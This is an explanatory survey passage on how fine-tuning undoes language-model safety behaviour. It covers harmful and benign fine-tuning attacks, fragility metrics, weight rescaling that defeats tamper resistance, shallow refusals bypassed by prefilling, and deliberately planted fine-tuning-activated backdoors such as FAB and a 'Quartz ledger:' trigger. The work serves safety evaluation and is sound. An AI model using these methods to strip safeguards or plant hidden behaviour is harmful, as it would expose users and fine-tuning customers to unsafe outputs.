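# Hidden changes to how easily a model's safety behaviour can later be retrained away

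## How two models can answer alike but retrain differently

A large language model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers set the weights by training. They compare the model's output with the output they want, work out which direction to move each weight to bring the two closer, move it slightly in that direction, and repeat. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. After a first, enormous round of training on general text, developers usually train the model further on much smaller datasets chosen for a purpose, which is called fine-tuning.

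Much of what makes a chatbot safe to release comes from fine-tuning. In refusal training, developers train the model to imitate refusals of harmful requests, or reward it for refusing, until it declines such requests in general. In unlearning, they train it to lose particular knowledge, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens. The material they want to remove is called the forget set. Neither treatment is final, because anyone who has the weights can continue training the model, as can customers of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service.

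Two checkpoints can answer alike today but need different amounts of further training to undo a safety behaviour. Suppose someone fine-tunes a released model (the reference model) and hands back a second checkpoint that refuses the same requests and solves the same problems. One of the two may still lose its refusals after a tenth of the training that the other needs.

The usual safety test cannot detect this, because it measures only the model's current answers. An evaluator gives the model a list of harmful requests and reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a typical version in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, with 330 harmful instructions, thirty in each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response for harm from 1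 to 5, and the reported rate is the share that scored 5.

### What ten examples undid in 2023, and since

Qi and colleagues wanted to know what happens to that rate when a customer fine-tunes. Fine-tuning in their setting means finding the change to the weights, Δθ, that makes the sum

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

as small as possible, where θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the response to imitate. The sum rewards a high probability for the chosen responses. Nothing in it refers to refusals, so nothing in it holds them in place.

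Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. The rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty, and a hundred did no better than fifty. The ten-example run on Llama-2 took five gradient steps, or updates to the weights. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general from a small number of examples.

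Training on data chosen to remove a safety behaviour is called harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also tried benign fine-tuning, on ordinary data with no harmful content. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. (The starting rates differ from the earlier ones because the standing instructions differed.) This damage is much smaller than that from harmful fine-tuning, but a customer could cause it by accident.

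These models are long out of date, and OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that made the GPT-3.5 result possible. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on 2 July 2026, and the remaining customers lose it on 6 January 2027. The finding still holds for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples and found that the attack success rate rose during training.

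The broadest recent evidence comes from *TamperBench*, in which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, against 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. For each attack on each model, they searched over forty trial settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, where a higher score means the answer is more useful to someone with bad intentions. All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case, including five whose makers had trained them specifically to withstand tampering.

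If someone who searches hard enough can train the safety out of any model, then we can't tell two checkpoints apart by whether this is possible, but we might still tell them apart by how much training it takes.

### Fragility, with a kind of training and a budget attached

The fragility of a safety behaviour is how little later training it takes to undo it, and durability is the opposite. Any measure of either must specify the training used. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) do this for the recovery of a capability in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They first fix an attack protocol, which specifies which weights may change, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step size, and how the training examples are drawn. They then define recovery time as the first training step at which the model's expected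 loss (its average error) on the attack data falls to a chosen level, or as infinite if the loss never reaches that level.

With ASR in place of the loss, the same idea covers refusals. For a checkpoint θ, a training procedure A and a threshold s,

T(θ; A, s) = the smallest number of steps t at which ASR(θₜ) ≥ s,

where θₜ is the checkpoint after t steps of A. A small T means a fragile checkpoint. Nobody trains forever, so there is also an attack budget, the data, steps and compute allowed to whoever does the retraining, and a checkpoint still below the threshold at the end gets a T of "more than the budget".

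In practice, evaluators read T off a curve of ASR against training steps, and the whole curve is worth keeping. One checkpoint's ASR might rise immediately and level off at 40%, while another's stays low for two hundred steps and then climbs to 90%. Which checkpoint is more fragile depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses, so more careful measurement can't settle the question.

The data matter as much as the number of steps. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, plot such curves for a Llama-2-7B model with refusal training. The harmful score climbs substantially with the number of steps on purely harmful data, but barely changes on SST2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is also a harmless dataset, did erode refusals in the 2023 experiments. A checkpoint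 could therefore be durable under one harmless dataset and fragile under another, so "benign fine-tuning" is too broad a category for defining fragility. When Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the SST2 data, the harmful score rose with the proportion of harmful examples, while accuracy on the reviews stayed about the same. A customer who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the rise in the harmful score.

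A checkpoint's response to further training may be a stable property of the checkpoint, or it may depend mostly on the random order of the batches. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this on a very small scale. The study used 114 checkpoints from a one-layer transformer (the network design behind current language models) learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong continued training from each checkpoint three times with a temporary change to one training setting and three times without, then compared the test losses. At 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for about 93% of the relevant variance in the response, and differences between repeat runs accounted for the rest. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% at 1,000 steps and 53% at 2,000.

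Truong therefore counts two checkpoints as alike only for a given family of interventions and a given horizon. Claims about fragility should specify both too. The percentages come from arithmetic in a toy network, so they are probably a poor guide to refusals in a large one. Still, the decline with the horizon is a good reason to repeat long runs.

### The smallest example

Two models with different weights can compute exactly the same function, and therefore give the same outputs, but respond differently to training. Their response depends on the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes, and the two models can have different gradients. This can happen even in models with only two weights.

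The model f(x) = a·b·x has two weights, a and b. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so they give the same output for every x, and no test of the outputs could tell them apart. At x = 1 both output 1, which can stand for an intact safety behaviour, and an output of 0 can stand for its removal. Retraining then pushes both towards 0 at x = 1, using the squared loss L = ½f².

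The gradient's components are ∂L/∂a = f·b and ∂L/∂b = f·a, so each weight's component has the other weight as a factor. Plain gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where the step size η is 0.01 here.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient (∂L/∂a, ∂L/∂b) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Weights after one step | (0.99, 0.99) | (9.999, 0) |
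| Output after one step | 0.9801 | 0 |

One step fully retrains the second model but leaves the first at about 0.98. The first needs fifty steps to fall by half.

Multiplying out the new weights shows where the difference comes from:

(a − ηfb)(b − ηfa) = f·[1 − η(a² + b²) + η²f²].

The last term is 0.0001 for both models, which is small enough to ignore. Without it, the output changes by about −η·f·(a² + b²). This first-order approximation treats the output as linear in the weights over the short distance they move. The factor a² + b² sets the speed of the change, and it is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second.

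The factor has a general meaning. At x = 1 the output changes at rate b as a moves and at rate a as b moves, so a² + b² is the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Large networks obey the same approximation. One small step of gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data by about η times the squared length of that loss's gradient. For a loss on other prompts, such as the ones in a safety test, a dot product replaces the squared length:

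change in test loss ≈ −η · (gradient of test loss) · (gradient of training loss).

Let the test loss measure how far the model is from complying with harmful requests. Training moves the model towards compliance quickly when the gradients of the training loss and the test loss are large and point the same way. The formula applies whether or not the training data looks harmful, so ordinary data can also weaken refusals.

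The example also shows why the definition of fragility has to include the training procedure. With a step size of 1, the first model reaches 0 in a single step and the second overshoots to about −98. Someone who can choose the step size for each model can bring either one to 0 in a single step, and other optimisers rescale the steps differently. Some of the differences an evaluator sees under fixed training settings will therefore disappear once an attacker tunes those settings.

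### The same slack in real networks

Transformers contain pairs of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the output unchanged. Rosati and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the rescaled weights is equivalent to descent on the original ones with larger steps in some directions and smaller steps in others. In the two-weight case, training from (a, b) = (10, 0.1) is equivalent to training from (1, 1) with a hundredth of the step size on a and a hundred times the step size on b.

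They then tried it on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after training it to lose the ability to do a particular classification task. Recovering the ability took 280 retraining steps, but only 25 after a rescaling that left the model's outputs and internal representations unchanged. Both runs used the same batches and the same set of candidate step sizes. Tuning the step size closes the gap in the toy model, but it did not do so here, at least within that set. The comparison used a single random seed.

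A larger test used two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of one model's training data but not the other's. Rosati and colleagues retrained both on multiple-choice questions about such biology, with a budget of 293 updates. As released, the filtered model learned more slowly, reaching 58.5% accuracy on the training questions against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling alone brought the filtered model to 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction slowed its learning, raising the median number of updates it needed to reach 60% from 125 to 225. The filtered model, as released, needed 150.

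Rosati and colleagues suggest that the resistance credited to filtering may be little more than an accident of how the weights are scaled. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from three seeds, one optimiser and one budget, and they acknowledge that filtering can slow an attack in other ways. But it is hard to dispute the narrower claim that two checkpoints with the same outputs, apart from rounding, differed by 100 updates in how long retraining took, and that changing the scaling reversed which of two models looked safer.

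Some changes to a model's weights preserve its outputs without affecting how it responds to ordinary retraining. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studies one in the last layer of a classifier, where adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of the ordinary loss also stays the same, so training on that loss alone updates both versions identically. Their updates differ only when the training objective also penalises the size of the weights. A difference in weights between two checkpoints therefore does not prove that they differ in fragility.

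In practice, two checkpoints that behave alike seldom compute exactly the same function, so a difference can go unnoticed in a second, more ordinary way. Evaluators often have the model produce its most probable token at each point, as Qi and colleagues did. If one checkpoint gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.6, both will refuse and get the same score, but retraining has to lower that probability less in the second before it stops refusing.

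The order of past training can create this kind of gap. Rosati and colleagues analyse a one-weight model trained on a single harmful example among a series of safe ones. Each later safe update shrinks the harmful example's effect on the output by a constant fraction but never erases it, so the earlier the example came, the longer the harmful behaviour takes to restore. They found a corresponding trend in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where recovery was faster when the target data had come later in training.

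### Where hidden differences matter

In the simplest case, a checkpoint declines harmful requests as well as the reference model does, but a short fine-tuning run on harmful or even benign data is enough to make it comply.

Removed knowledge can also return easily. After unlearning, a model may fail every question on the forget set and then regain the answers with a little further training, which researchers call relearning. Rosati and colleagues also give an example of this using the two-weight model. The settings (0, 1) and (0, 0) both output 0 for every input, so an evaluator looking at the outputs would call both perfectly unlearned. But when each is trained towards an output of x, with inputs of 1 and −1 and a step size of 1, the first reaches (1, 1) in one step and is exactly right, while the second has a gradient of zero and never changes.

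A fine-tuning-activated behaviour is absent from the released model and appears once a user fine-tunes it, perhaps on unrelated data. In this case, the user doing the retraining may be the victim. The released weights produce a negligible amount of the unwanted output, but to first order, gradient steps on ordinary training data increase it.

A hidden change can also make a model harder to retrain, as it did for the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. Developers of open-weight models sometimes aim for this, calling it tamper-resistant training. The slower retraining may reflect real protection, or it may come from how the weights are scaled, which an attacker can reverse beforehand in one pass that takes little compute. Rosati and colleagues show that a guarantee based only on a model's outputs or representations can cover no more retraining steps than the fastest equivalent setting of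 the weights would need. A checkpoint that resists retraining as received may therefore have an equivalent setting that retrains much faster.

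## Fragility left behind by ordinary safety training

The models with rescaled weights lost their safety behaviour under retraining because researchers had altered them on purpose. A developer acting in good faith can also make a model fragile in this way through the choice of safety training.

### Safe until someone trained it on harmless chat

A clear example comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which describes a new way to make a model harmless. Most safety training scores the model's text, but this method scores its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. The researchers use a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to detect whether the answer is harmful. They then train the model until the probe stops detecting harm.

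*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The researchers first removed its refusals by abliteration, which estimates the directions in the activations that go with refusing and suppresses them. The resulting model complied with harmful requests and scored 0.76 on StrongREJECT. They then trained harmlessness back in, over at most 50 steps. At each step the model answered a batch of harmful and benign prompts, and the weights moved to reduce

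(1/n) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · (drift from the starting model on ordinary instructions),

where n is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k, with positive scores meaning harmful. The first part reaches zero once every score is at or below −1. The weight β sets how strongly the second part holds ordinary answers in place. All the changes went into a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices that leaves the original weights fixed.

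The probes had to change during training too, because with fixed probes the activations moved across the probes' boundary while the model went on complying. The researchers either updated the probes after each step or retrained them from scratch. They used both methods with a single linear probe and with a set of sixteen non-linear ones, which gave four checkpoints to test.

Some of these checkpoints looked more resistant to attack than the original chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with an agreeable phrase, the checkpoint trained with sixteen continuously updated probes scored 0.07, compared with 0.59 for the original. A new round of abliteration raised the checkpoint's score by 0.04 and the original's by 0.67.

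The researchers then merged each adapter into the weights and trained a new LoRA adapter on 400 conversations. As a reference, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct the same way on the same data. In one version of the data all the conversations were benign, and in five others between 20% and 100% were harmful. They ran each version with three random seeds, which changed the adapter's initial values and the order of the data. They then scored the answers to 40 harmful prompts.

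| Checkpoint | Before | After benign data only | After 40% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Sixteen probes, continuously updated | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| One probe, retrained | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Sixteen probes, retrained | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The fourth probe-trained checkpoint also lost its safety after training on benign data. An evaluator who saw only the "Before" column would have had no reason to prefer Llama 3 8B Instruct to the two checkpoints that scored 0.09 and 0.08.

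The ranking depends on the data, though. With 20% harmful conversations, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.86 and the checkpoint with sixteen continuously updated probes reached 0.66. Oddly, that checkpoint did worse on purely benign data than on any mixture containing harmful examples.

It's unclear how much the random seed affected the results. The researchers report standard deviations of around 0.3 for many of these averages and attribute them to the repeat runs. But the untouched starting checkpoints have similar standard deviations without any repeat runs, so the spread probably reflects differences between prompts. Even so, a gap of 0.7 is unlikely to be noise.

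The researchers suggest a possible but untested explanation, which is that each probe-trained checkpoint is a compliant model with a small update on top, and further fine-tuning overrides the update. The scores after benign fine-tuning fit this, since all three in the table are above the underlying model's 0.76. But the comparison can't isolate the cause, because Llama 3 8B Instruct had different safety training from the other checkpoints and also never had its refusals removed. A better control would apply ordinary refusal training to the same abliterated model, using an adapter of the same size, and then run the same benign fine-tuning.

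The way a model avoids harmful answers may also affect how easily its safety behaviour can be retrained away. The probe-trained checkpoints explicitly refused in at most 1% of cases. Instead, they often misread the request (one answered a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish") or produced broken text. Fine-tuning on coherent, relevant answers directly discourages both habits but need not discourage plain refusals. This explanation is conjecture, but anyone who read the transcripts would have seen that these models were safe in an unusual way.

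### Refusals that live in the first few words

The best-known account of fragile refusals is that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls such alignment shallow. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers took the base model, which had no safety training, and began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from general text that refusals tend to continue as refusals.

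Safety training can exploit this shortcut. For a request x, the probability of a harmful answer made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can bring the probability of a whole harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. Qi and colleagues tested for this by comparing safety-trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The difference was much larger in the first few tokens than later on. An attacker can get past those tokens by prefilling, which means writing the start of the answer for the model. Prefilling ten tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 51.5% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

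This concentration in the first few tokens also helps explain why retraining is fast. A refusing model gives the first words of a compliant answer a very low probability, so the loss and gradient from a harmful training example are largest on those words. When a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the output probabilities changed most in the earliest tokens.

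Fine-tuning on benign data can have a similar effect. Chat models learn to open helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many datasets go straight to the answer, so the first updates are again large at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates also disrupt the openings of refusals. Ten updates on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1%. The full run of more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%.

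Two experiments tested the account. The first raised the step size gradually over the first ten updates, which cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8% without making the summaries worse. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the rate was about the same with the change (89.4%) as without it (88.9%). The second experiment made the alignment deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This model's attack success rate was 2.1% after fine-tuning on SAMSum and 55.2% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Deeper alignment therefore seems to help a lot against benign data but only somewhat against harmful data. The deepened model also had more safety training in total, which may explain part of the gain.

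*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that the depth of safety training varies with the training method. It compares a staged curriculum with standard DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). Across three models, the curriculum suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total. Average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO, and the models resisted prefilling better.

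Resistance to prefilling, which is easy to test, doesn't guarantee durability under fine-tuning. One probe-trained checkpoint was more resistant to prefilling than Llama 3 8B Instruct, scoring 0.07 against 0.59, but it lost its safety when fine-tuned on harmless conversations that left Instruct almost unchanged. The prefilling test used a single agreeable opening, so it doesn't establish how deep the checkpoint's safety went.

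Shallow alignment also describes only a model's output, not its internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through an answer, and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer. A model's activations can therefore clearly indicate harm long after the point in an answer where its training makes it refuse.

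### Springing back towards pre-training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that later fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pre-trained behaviour because pre-training, the first round on general text, uses far more data than safety training. They call this tendency elasticity. If training on a dataset Dₐ turns a model p₀ into p₁, elasticity exists when some simple procedure, using a dataset much smaller than Dₐ, brings p₁ back to within a fixed distance of p₀.

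Their argument treats the model as a file compressor. A good compressor spends about −log₂ p bits on a token to which it gives probability p, so its average code length is the same quantity as the training loss. Take three datasets: D₁ for pre-training, D₂ for safety training, and a small D₃ for later fine-tuning. A single model that compresses all three has to use something like their average, weighted by size:

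p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|).

Enlarging D₃ pulls this average away from both older datasets, the pre-training data D₁ and the safety data D₂. Ji and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the compression of D₂ then worsens faster than that of D₁ by a factor of order |D₁|/|D₂|. If D₁ were ten thousand times as large as D₂, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly ten thousand times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

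The proof depends on the large simplification that a model fits all three datasets together. In practice, developers fine-tune last and don't return to the earlier data, and Rosati and colleagues found that the order of training affects how easily a behaviour comes back. The proof also assumes that responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and many are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the proof's main theoretical limitation.

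Their experiments do not depend on the proof. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned each version on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions with more safety training began safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. This pattern, which they call rebound, also appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The order of the final scores matters most, since a model that starts higher can fall faster simply because it has further to fall. The early drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models (they tested 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

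Rebound doesn't clearly follow from the theorem. Taken at face value, the spring law implies that a larger safety dataset acts like a stiffer spring, so the behaviour learned from it should change less, but in the experiments it changed more.

The newest test examines whether fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pre-trained version. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different subsets of a benign instruction dataset. Examples with large gradients left Qwen closer to its pre-trained version than examples with moderate gradients did (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from its safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). Llama showed the same pattern, and both models complied with more harmful requests.

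That fits elasticity, but the more direct evidence is weaker. When Bach and colleagues checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pre-trained weights, they found modest effects in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. They also didn't vary the amount of safety training, so they didn't test rebound.

### Safety data that resembles the customer's data

A third account is that fragility depends on how similar the safety training data is to the later fine-tuning data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model trained on a narrow range of safety examples overfits to them, so later training on similar material damages its safety behaviour most. They built their own chat models from Llama-2-7B so that they could control the safety data. For each later fine-tuning dataset, they compared internal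 representations of its examples with those of about 7,700 safety examples. They then trained one model on the most similar safety examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection.

After training on 5,000 safety examples, the three models all gave harmful answers to about 7% of test prompts. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate to 44.7% for the model with similar safety data, 41.3% for the random selection and 39.7% for dissimilar data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the rates were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%. This order matches the hypothesis, but the choice of safety data changed the rate by only three to five percentage points, while fine-tuning added about thirty. After fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the order reversed, with 67.0% for similar data and 69.7% for dissimilar data.

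Hsiung and colleagues report differences of up to 10.33 points, but some of the larger gaps come from Llama-2-13B, where the models were not equally safe to begin with. Before fine-tuning, the 13B model whose safety data was similar to the later fine-tuning data gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the model with dissimilar safety data. Similarity probably does affect how durable safety training is, but by less than 10.33 points.

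### Where the accounts disagree

The findings conflict most sharply over whether more safety data helps. Rebound implies that it eventually hurts, but Hsiung and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B suggest the opposite. Models given 1,000 random safety examples, 5,000 random ones and the full set gave harmful answers 56.3%, 41.3% and 32.3% of the time after training on Alpaca, and 76.3%, 66.7% and 64.0% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples. On the harmful data, the model with the full set lost more safety from its safer start, as rebound predicts, but it still gave harmful answers least often. Both teams drew their safety data from BeaverTails, but Hsiung and colleagues mixed theirs into general instruction training. That may explain the disagreement, though neither team tested it.

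The accounts also differ over whether a checkpoint has a single level of fragility. The depth and elasticity accounts mostly describe the checkpoint, so they suggest that fragility rankings will be similar across fine-tuning datasets. The overlap account predicts that rankings will change with the data, as they did for the probe-trained checkpoints. Nobody measured data similarity in that experiment, so it is stronger evidence that rankings depend on the data than that overlap is the reason.

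A smaller dispute concerns the size of the early updates. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a gradual start prevented most of the damage from SAMSum. Bach and colleagues found that capping the size of the gradients was not enough, and concluded that the choice of examples matters in its own right. Their most damaging examples were mostly short-answer tasks where the chat model would have written at length, which fits the idea that mismatched openings cause the damage. Other explanations of how benign data weakens refusals are based on the curvature of the loss.

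Few of these predictions have support from recent models. The drift towards pre-training appears in models from 2024, and the 2026 curriculum results concern depth and prefilling. The evidence for rebound and overlap comes mainly from Llama 2 and early Gemma models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of either effect in a current frontier model is unknown.

### What in a recipe should prompt a check

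Nobody has measured how well any feature of a training recipe predicts fragility, so the following features can justify a fine-tuning test but can't replace one. Models trained with a conventional recipe can also be fragile. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, lost its refusals once a fifth of the fine-tuning conversations were harmful.

- The developer added safety late, as a small update or merged adapter, to a model that otherwise complies with harmful requests. An "uncensored" or abliterated starting model is the plainest case.
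- The training objective penalised harmful output or activations without giving the model examples of good refusals. Broken text and strange misreadings in the transcripts are a clue.
- Nearly all refusals start with the same few words, and the safety data contains no examples of a model recovering after a harmful beginning.
- The safety dataset is small, or closely resembles the data on which customers are likely to fine-tune.
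- The developer changed the order, amount or method of safety training between two releases and compared them only on present answers.
- The evidence of robustness comes entirely from prompts, prefilling or abliteration, with no fine-tuning on benign data.

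## Fragility planted so that fine-tuning switches on a bad behaviour

The developers of the probe-trained checkpoints made their model fragile by accident while trying to make it safe. A publisher could also deliberately release a model that passes the usual safety tests but starts to misbehave, in a way the publisher chose in advance, when a user trains it on harmless data. The publisher never sees the user's data and doesn't need to do anything after uploading the model. Because the user picked every training example, they have little reason to suspect the resulting model.

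### How this differs from an ordinary backdoor

An ordinary backdoor is triggered by something in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that correctly answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A poisoned version does the same unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. An evaluator would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor, but the behaviour is already present in the released weights.

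Some attackers make backdoors resistant to fine-tuning, so that the trigger phrase keeps working after a user has trained the model. The attack success rate (ASR) on prompts containing the phrase is high both before and after that training, so an evaluator who knew the phrase could catch the backdoor at release. A fine-tuning-activated behaviour has a low ASR at release, even when the evaluator knows exactly what to look for, and the user's own training then raises it.

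Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, built what they present as the first attack of this kind on language models. They call it FAB, for "finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors". FAB looks for weights θ that make the sum

D(θ) + λ · B(ft(θ))

as small as possible. D(θ) measures how far the released model's answers are from a clean model's. ft(θ) is the checkpoint that results when the attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning, and B is that checkpoint's loss on examples of the bad behaviour, so B is small when the checkpoint misbehaves. The weight λ sets the balance. The first part rewards normal behaviour now, and the second rewards bad behaviour later. The full objective also rewards bad behaviour after random changes to the weights, which helps the attack work under kinds of training that the simulation didn't cover.

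Researchers call this approach meta-learning because it trains a model to respond in a particular way to further training. Some tamper-resistant training uses the same idea to make bad behaviour harder to bring out through fine-tuning.

### Subtracting what the same training does to a clean model

In the most serious test, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues started from two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the compromised and clean versions of each on four public datasets: Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they reused the harmful instructions and five-point harm scale from the 2023 GPT-3.5 experiments, but counted scores of 4 or 5 as successes instead of only 5.

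Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in any chat model, so the clean versions are needed as a baseline. After fine-tuning on OpenMathInstruct, the compromised 1B model's ASR rose 78.8 points, from 14.2% to 93.0%, while the clean model's rose 5.9 points, from 13.9% to 19.8%. The training data alone can't explain the 72.9-point difference between these increases.

For a suspect checkpoint S and a reference model R that receive the same training,

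difference of changes = [ASR(S after) − ASR(S before)] − [ASR(R after) − ASR(R before)].

Applying the formula to all eight comparisons gives the last column below. The other figures are ASR in per cent.

| Model and user's data | Clean, before → after | FAB, before → after | Difference of changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, Alpaca | 13.9 → 10.6 | 14.2 → 51.5 | 40.6 |
| 1B, CodeAlpaca | 13.9 → 32.6 | 14.2 → 82.8 | 49.9 |
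| 1B, OpenMathInstruct | 13.9 → 19.8 | 14.2 → 93.0 | 72.9 |
| 1B, PubMedQA | 13.9 → 8.8 | 14.2 → 73.6 | 64.5 |
| 3B, Alpaca | 4.4 → 11.0 | 3.1 → 55.5 | 45.8 |
| 3B, CodeAlpaca | 4.4 → 42.7 | 3.1 → 89.9 | 48.5 |
| 3B, OpenMathInstruct | 4.4 → 24.2 | 3.1 → 94.7 | 71.8 |
| 3B, PubMedQA | 4.4 → 22.5 | 3.1 → 92.1 | 70.9 |

Ranking the datasets by final ASR can give the wrong order. The compromised 1B model ended at 82.8% after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca's programming data and 73.6% after PubMedQA. But CodeAlpaca also weakened the clean model's refusals, while PubMedQA slightly strengthened them. When the clean model's results are subtracted, PubMedQA has the larger effect, by about 15 points.

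Subtracting the starting rates changes little here, because FAB had made them nearly equal. It matters more when two checkpoints start further apart.

ASR can't exceed 100%, so if fine-tuning on a dataset removes refusals from any model, both checkpoints will end near 100% and the difference between them will be small whatever was hidden. A small difference is therefore informative only if the reference model's ASR is still well below 100% after fine-tuning.

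A large difference isn't evidence of intent either. Nobody planted anything in the checkpoint trained against sixteen continuously updated probes, but with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference, benign fine-tuning gives a difference of 0.73 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The two scales aren't equivalent, but an accident can produce an effect this large.

The measure also depends on the test prompts. In a further experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues set up the 1B model to insert the word "McDonald" into its answers only after a user had fine-tuned it and only when the prompt contained the keyword "sudo". After fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, the model did so in 68.1% of answers to prompts with the keyword and 0.1% of answers to prompts without it. An evaluator who ran a trial fine-tune and then tested with ordinary prompts would probably have missed the behaviour.

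Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how much the jailbreak figures in the table vary across repeat runs. Also, to preserve the compromised models' ordinary behaviour, they used some data from the same four public datasets that later stood in for the user's data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the jailbreak attack works on data the attacker never used, though a real attacker could guess that users will choose popular datasets.

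### How much the user's choices matter

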